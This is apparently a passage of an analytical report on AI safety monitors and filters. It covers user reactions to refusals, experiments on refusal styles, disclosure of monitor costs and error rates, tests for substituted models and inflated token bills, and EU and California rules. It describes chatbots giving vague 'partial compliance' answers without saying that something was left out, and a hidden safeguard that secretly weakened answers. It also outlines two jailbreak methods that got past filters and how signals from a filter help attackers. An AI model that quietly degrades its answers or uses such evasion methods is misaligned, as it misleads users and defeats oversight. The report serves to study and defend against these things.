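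When people who opposed the interventions gave a reason, it was mostly about quality. In 39% of these posts, the writer said the replacements were inadequate, and in 30% the writer praised GPT-4o's way of conversing. In only 15% did the writer appeal to users' rights. A post could count towards two reasons. These reasons fit the suspicion of inaccuracy, or at least of a worse product, better than they fit any theory about OpenAI's finances.

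But Wu's categories were poorly suited to detecting suspicions about money. None of them covers suspected commercial motives, and under the rules for sorting demands, criticism of such motives counts only if the post also names something OpenAI owes its users. A post saying only that OpenAI was rerouting people to save money might have been placed among the general complaints about trust, or in no category at all. The study reports no figures for financial suspicions, and low ones would have been little evidence that such suspicions were rare.

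The sorting is also provisional. Wu has so far checked it only for the reasons people gave, using a sample of 200 posts on which one human researcher and five language models agreed moderately well. Wu has not yet checked the figures for demands, including the 20.85%, in this way.

Neither study can show what ordinary users think. Platformer put ChatGPT's audience at 700 million people a week in August 2025, so the 6,270 accounts in Wu's sample amount to fewer than one user in 100,000. These accounts were also active, averaging nearly ten posts each. Many people who never posted may have felt the same way, or may not have noticed any change.

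### Experiments on refusals and moderation

Experiments avoid some of these problems because the researchers choose who sees what. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 480 people in the United States each rate eight exchanges with a chatbot, 3,840 in all. Each participant received a question and a reason for asking it. One question was a request for classic jokes. The researchers told some participants to imagine they were collecting jokes for a light-hearted book, and others to imagine they wanted to use the jokes to offend people.

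The chatbot then answered in full, refused flatly, refused with an explanation, offered a safer topic, or gave a vague, general answer without saying it had left anything out, which Zheng and colleagues call partial compliance. Participants rated each response on seven-point scales.

Flat refusals lowered ratings the most, including those for helpfulness, satisfaction and willingness to use the chatbot again. Partial compliance lowered them less than half as much. Explaining the refusal helped somewhat, mainly by making the chatbot seem more open about its decision. Ratings depended most on whether the response matched what the participant had expected. The reason for asking made almost no difference by itself, and participants preferred a full answer even when playing someone with a harmful purpose.

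If people dislike refusals even when the refusal is right, as in that last finding, then angry posts are poor evidence that a filter made a mistake, and even weaker evidence that the company had a bad motive. However, the participants were only role-playing, and a scientist whose real question is blocked has more reason to be annoyed than someone imagining a book of jokes.

The gain in goodwill that Zheng and colleagues measured makes partial compliance look attractive to a company that wants to keep its customers happy, but it could easily turn into a loss once users know that the practice exists. The experiment leaves out this danger, which is the main one, because participants rated each answer immediately and never found out that the chatbot had deliberately held something back. Anthropic's hidden safeguard on Fable 5 caused outrage when users made a similar discovery, although bad advice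 on an expensive engineering project does more harm than a vague answer to a question about chemicals.

Zheng and colleagues also found that nine language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used partial compliance less than other kinds of refusal. If companies had designed refusals mainly to please customers, the models might have used it more. This is slight evidence against a purely commercial explanation of how models refuse. But the companies may not have known what users preferred, and the automated scoring systems often used to train models tended to rate partial compliance poorly.

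Researchers have studied fairness more directly on social media. Patel and Wohn (2024), in *Content Moderation Justice and Fairness on Social Media*, describe earlier work in which users saw the removal of a post as fairer when they received an explanation. AI companies can explain their decisions only up to a point, because a precise explanation also helps people who are probing the filter. A notice that names the general subject and the model that took over reveals much less, and it would have addressed one of the main complaints about ChatGPT's safety routing.

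*Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (Zhang, 2022) reports a survey experiment in which US Facebook users saw a series of moderation decisions attributed variously to paid contractors, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a jury of users. They saw the expert panels as more legitimate than the algorithms or the juries, but whether they agreed with a decision affected its perceived legitimacy more than who had made it.

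If the same is true of AI, good procedure alone can't convince users that a filter is legitimate. A biologist who thinks their question was harmless will tend to see blocking it as illegitimate, however carefully the company wrote its rules, and reducing false positives may do more for trust than any statement of good intentions. Outside expert review might also help, though people may judge a chatbot that refuses them in private differently from a platform that removes a public post.

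Participants in these studies were never asked whether they thought a safeguard existed to make money. Zheng and colleagues had participants rate each response in ten ways, including its transparency and how frustrating it was, but none of the ten concerned the company's reasons for refusing. The studies therefore can't show how common the suspicion is, or whether it reduces trust more than an ordinary false positive does. A poll of general trust in AI companies wouldn't show this either, because people may distrust OpenAI and still think its safeguards against self-harm are sincere, or see those safeguards as a sensible precaution against lawsuits without distrusting the company.

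A fairly simple experiment could test whether charging customers for safety checks causes distrust. Researchers could show everyone the same blocked request, tell one group that the company pays for the check and another that the customer does, and ask both why they think the company runs it. If the second group mentioned money much more often, the charge would be a cause of distrust, which a company could reduce by paying for the checks itself. If the two groups gave similar answers, the suspicion would probably come from what people already thought of the company, and making the checks free would do little to change it.

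## What companies disclose about monitor costs, and what outsiders can check

Users have to guess at the motives behind a safeguard partly because they know little about how it performs or what it costs. A company can disclose that a monitor exists, when it acted, how often it makes mistakes, how much computing it uses, and who pays for it. Knowing one of these facts reveals little about the others. For example, someone who receives a refusal notice knows that a filter acted, but not how much it cost to run.

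| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| That a monitor exists | Yes, for misuse filters and auto mode | Yes, for Auto-review and ChatGPT's safety routing | Yes, for Gemini's filters and for Model Armor, which it sells separately |
| When it acted | Category of refusal, answering model, list of blocked actions | Reasons for denials and review transcripts in Codex | A reason for blocked Gemini requests, as of 2025 |
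| Error rates | Published for misuse filters and auto mode | Published for Auto-review | Unclear |
| Computing cost | About 1% for misuse filters on one model, no percentage for auto mode | No figure in the Auto-review documentation | Unclear |
| Who pays | Stated by plan and by type of block | Free with a ChatGPT account, unclear with an API key | Developers pay for Model Armor by the amount of text, unclear for Gemini's own filters |

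"Unclear" doesn't mean that Google refuses to disclose something. Google and OpenAI have both disclosed that they charge for another kind of hidden work, reasoning tokens. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) quotes documentation in which each company told developers that they pay for these tokens, including those they cannot read.

Anthropic gives percentages for its misuse filters, but says only that auto mode uses "a small number of extra tokens per tool call" (a tool call is an action such as running a command). Customers can't calculate a cost from that phrase because it could mean several things. For example, a check that reads 20,000 tokens from the cache and writes one word adds very few new tokens, but it still reads a lot of text.

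OpenAI's usage dashboard for Codex can show how many turns the reviewer took, but not what they cost, as the customer on OpenAI's forum discovered. A thousand reviews would appear as a thousand turns whether they used 2,000 tokens each, for a total of 2 million, or 50,000 each, for a total of 50 million.

### What a customer can see

Developers who use Anthropic's API get the most detailed records. If a filter blocks a request and no other model takes over, the response lists "refusal" as the reason it stopped. It usually includes a category too, but not always, so a developer's program should check the stop reason first. When Fable 5 launched, the categories were cybersecurity, biology and attempts to extract the model's thinking, according to Bricken and colleagues.

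If the developer has set up a fallback, the usage record has an entry for each model that handled the request. In one of Anthropic's examples, Fable's entry shows 408 input tokens and no output tokens, while Opus 4.8's shows 412 input tokens and 264 output tokens. The Opus entry is also labeled "fallback_message", which is the reliable sign that a replacement model answered.

Anthropic also marks the point in an answer where one model takes over from another, but a program that relies on this marker will miss most fallbacks in a long conversation. If a filter blocks the fifth of twelve messages and Anthropic sends the rest straight to Opus, the program will find one marker even though Opus wrote eight of the answers. With streaming there may be no marker, because Anthropic omits it when the filter acts before any text has reached the customer. A company that records only which model it requested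 will attribute all twelve answers to Fable.

The example record has no entry for the filter, so it doesn't show the filter's score, how close the request came to the threshold, or how much computing the filter used. A request that the probe flagged and the larger classifier cleared would look the same in the record as one that the probe never flagged.

A record that names the correct model can also mislead. Under Anthropic's original plan for the hidden filter on Fable 5, Fable would have written the weakened answers, so a record naming Fable would have been accurate but would not have helped the customer detect the weakening.

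Claude Code keeps a list of recently blocked actions, but according to Anthropic's documentation, the list omits actions it blocked because the classifier gave no usable verdict. In most sessions the agent gets only the name of the rule it broke, such as "Data Exfiltration". A debug log shows which model checked the action, but only when Claude Code makes its own classifier calls.

Customers can use those calls to measure part of the cost themselves. A company that sends its AI traffic through its own gateway could pick out the classifier calls, add up their tokens and compare the total with the rest of the session. This would show auto mode's share of the bill, which Anthropic's announcement doesn't include.

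Codex users can read the reviews themselves. OpenAI says that Codex saves review transcripts on the user's computer by default and lists up to ten recent denials in each conversation. A user could roughly price the reviews by estimating the number of tokens in the transcripts and multiplying by the list price of a similar model, but OpenAI's actual cost could be well above or below that figure.

### Testing for a substituted model

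All these records come from the company that runs the model. To check them, researchers have looked for ways to tell from outside whether a provider is using the model it advertises.

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tested several ways to detect substituted models, using open models so that they knew which one was running. Some of the substitutes were quantised, meaning that the model's numbers were stored less precisely to make it cheaper to run. Classifiers trained to recognise a model's writing style told quantised models from the originals about 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Exams were little help either, as Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on a broad test of knowledge and its quantised version scored 77.8%. Asking the model its name is unreliable because the provider can easily instruct it to give a different one.

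A statistical test comparing large samples of answers worked better on a large model, as long as the provider substituted a quantised version often enough. When only 20% of the answers came from the quantised version, the test did no better than chance.

The most sensitive software method uses log probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each token. It requires a trusted copy of the model for comparison, and outsiders don't have one for Claude or GPT. The provider must also release the log probabilities. In March 2025, OpenAI released them for up to 20 candidate tokens at each step, while Anthropic released none.

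Cai and colleagues saw more promise in trusted hardware, chips that can sign a statement identifying the software and model they are running. It reduced their test system's output by less than 3% when the system handled 64 requests at once. But the provider has to adopt the hardware, and outsiders need enough information about its software to interpret the signature.

Newer tests are better at detecting substituted models. *KBF* (2026) identifies models by the limits of what they know. It caught all 155 substitutions that mattered economically and raised no false alarms in 16 control tests. But it compares a reseller with the model's official service, so it can't check the official service.

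*AgentProv* (2026) found that text-based tests can also falsely accuse an honest provider of substituting another model, because the provider's standing instructions can change the model's writing enough to mislead them. It compares the model's choice of tools instead, and detected substitution in all 630 pairs of models tested. *API-TAIL* (2026) looks for individual answers that would be unusual for the advertised model, which helps it catch a provider that substitutes only occasionally.

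Some unofficial resellers appear to substitute models. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) describes one that charged the official price for GPT-5 while its answers matched those of GLM-4-9B, a cheap open model. This gives no reason to think that Anthropic or OpenAI does the same.

These tests could easily miss a hidden safeguard, because most safeguards affect few requests. An auditor could improve the odds by asking only about the subjects that trigger the safeguard, but would then need unfiltered answers for comparison. Even a successful test would show only that a different model had answered, because the answers would look the same whether the company had switched models for safety or to save money.

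### Testing the token count

Customers may be unable to check how many tokens an answer contains, even when they can read all of it. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* gives the example of "Damascus", which a model might produce as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus". A dishonest provider could report four, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus", and charge twice as much for the same word.

Requiring the provider to publish the model's token probabilities would rule out the most implausible splits. But in tests on a small Llama model, a provider that reported only plausible splits could still overcharge by up to 11.2% under the loosest definition of plausible, and by up to 0.28% under the strictest.

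The proposed remedy is to charge by the character. Customers can count characters, and splitting a word differently doesn't change how many it has. If a company charges $20 per million tokens and a token averages four characters, it could charge $5 per million characters and earn about the same overall. It would lose money on some answers, particularly in languages that need more tokens for the same number of characters. It could still pad its answers with unnecessary words.

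Charging by the character removes the incentive to misreport only if the customer can see the text. Hidden reasoning, whether from the main model or a monitor, is much harder to check. In *Token Inflation*, Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to fool three proposed audits and succeeded with all three.

One of the audits samples blocks of the hidden reasoning and checks whether they fit together and match the answer. A provider can pass by repeating genuine blocks. In the most permissive case, the repetition inflated the token count by an average of 1,469%, which would raise a $100 bill to about $1,569. Another audit, for reasoning customers can read, looks for suspicious token counts across many requests. Hoque and colleagues added 10,000 tokens to every tenth request, subtracted 41 from each of the others, and overcharged by about 51% without being detected.

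They conclude that an audit is weak whenever the company under suspicion supplies the evidence. They don't claim that a secure audit is impossible, and their attacks show what a provider could do without showing that any provider has done it.

*The More It Says, the More You Pay* (2026) tested 15 real services for token inflation, in which a provider secretly makes a model write more than it needs to, and found behaviour consistent with it in 7. In the test, the customer tries to make the model write more. If this has little effect, the provider may already have done the same, though the model might also be long-winded without any interference.

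Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *IMMACULATE*, propose random inspections. An auditor sends requests that look like any other customer's, then requires the provider to prove cryptographically that it ran the promised model. The proof doesn't reveal the model. Since only a few requests need one, the system reduces the provider's capacity by about 1%. The number of inspections needed for a 95% chance of catching a cheat is

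*N* = log(0.05) / log(1 − *αq*)

where *α* is the share of requests on which the provider cheats and *q* is the chance that inspecting one of those requests exposes it. If *α* is 10% and *q* is only 1%, the auditor needs about 3,000 inspections. At the 0.03% of traffic that Anthropic's hidden filter was meant to affect, the same formula gives about a million.

The signed billing records that Du and colleagues propose would also add fairly little processing, 54 to 66 milliseconds per request in their tests. Like the inspections, the records work only if the provider takes part.

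### Verifying what a monitor costs

None of these methods measures the cost of running a monitor. Substitution tests examine a model's answers, and token audits examine the tokens on a bill. Neither can detect a filter if the company includes its cost in the model's price. If the company bills for a check, an accurate token count shows the check's price but not how much computing it used.

Outsiders can at least judge whether a published figure is plausible. Anyone with the right hardware can repeat Anthropic's comparison of a probe and a separate classifier on Google's open models. The result makes Anthropic's 1% figure believable for the system it described in January 2026, but can't confirm what the company is running now.

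An auditor with access to the company's internal records could measure the overhead fairly easily. If a company used 10,000 chips to answer requests and another 120 to run classifiers, the overhead would be 1.2%. Probes are harder to measure because they run on the same chips as the main model, but they use so little computing that a rough estimate would be enough. Trusted hardware that signs a record each time a monitor runs might eventually allow a similar check without access to the company's internal records.

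### What would help an attacker

Anthropic defended its hidden filter partly by arguing that people can probe a safeguard they can see. That is a good reason to keep some information secret, but it hardly applies to a monitor's average cost.

Attackers benefit from learning when a filter acted, because they then know to try another wording. A numerical score would help them more, because they could see whether each change brought them closer to getting through. Companies are therefore right to keep scores secret. But hiding refusals as well would repeat the mistake Anthropic apologised for in June.

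Attackers would learn much more from a list of methods that work than from an overall miss rate, which shows only how hard an attack will be. Even so, Anthropic has described two kinds of attack that got past its earlier filters. One scatters a harmful question across harmless-looking pieces of text, and the other has the model use code words for dangerous chemicals. Anthropic published these descriptions along with the design of a stronger filter, in which testers had found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts. Waiting for the replacement before describing the flaws seems sensible.

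Both companies also publish the rules their action reviewers follow. Claude Code prints auto mode's default rules on request, and OpenAI keeps Auto-review's policy in a public code repository. An attacker planning a prompt injection would learn far more from those rules than from knowing what share of computing the reviewer uses.

A company can disclose that its filters add 1% to its computing without revealing which requests get through. Publishing the computing used for each request would be riskier. An attacker could see from a jump in that figure that the probe had triggered the larger classifier, even if the answer came back as normal. A quarterly average over all customers would avoid this problem.

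Attackers gain even less from knowing that a filter exists, because they usually learn this from the first refusal. Knowing who pays might lead them to test the filters whose blocked requests are free, but Anthropic already discloses which filters those are.

The other argument for secrecy is that a rival that knew a monitor's cost in dollars might work out something about the company's hardware or profit margin. A rival could learn much less from a percentage, which is only the ratio of two amounts the company keeps secret. Anthropic evidently thought the risk was acceptable when it published its own percentage.

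If companies published only their monitors' overhead, customers who compared them on it might reward a careless company, because a low figure may mean either that a monitor is efficient or that it misses a lot. Companies would also need to publish error rates, ideally from tests that they all run in the same way.

### What the law requires

The safety and security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) covers companies whose models could cause large-scale harm. A company that signs must write a framework that includes a high-level description of its safety measures, and must give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these models, within five business days of confirming the framework. It must also report to the Office on the measures it has put in place.

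This should show the regulator, at least in general terms, that a company uses monitors. The Code's list of what a framework must contain doesn't include wrongly blocked requests, computing overhead or charges to customers. Its introduction does recognise the problem of false positives by encouraging safeguards that reduce biological risks without unduly limiting useful biomedical work. A separate transparency chapter covers the documentation that the AI Act requires for general-purpose models.

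Companies can comply with the AI Act without following the Code, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models, including by requesting information. It could probably ask for a monitor's error rates if they mattered to a serious risk. It would have a weaker case for asking about costs, and customers might not see the answer.

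*California SB 53* (2025) gives the public more information. It requires developers of the largest models, if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million, to publish a framework describing how they reduce catastrophic risks and how they review whether their measures are adequate. Before releasing a new model, they must also publish any general restrictions on its use and a summary of their risk assessments. These rules would normally cover a filter against bioweapons but mostly not auto mode, because the law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident.

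SB 53 doesn't require developers to publish when a filter acted, how often it wrongly blocks people, what it costs to run or who pays. It prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks and how the developer manages them, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. A company that knowingly understated how many bioweapons requests its filter missed could violate the law. A false overhead figure is less likely to violate it, unless the figure misled people about how well the filter worked. A developer that included cost figures in its framework could redact them if necessary to protect a trade secret, but it would have to explain the redaction and keep the unredacted version for five years.
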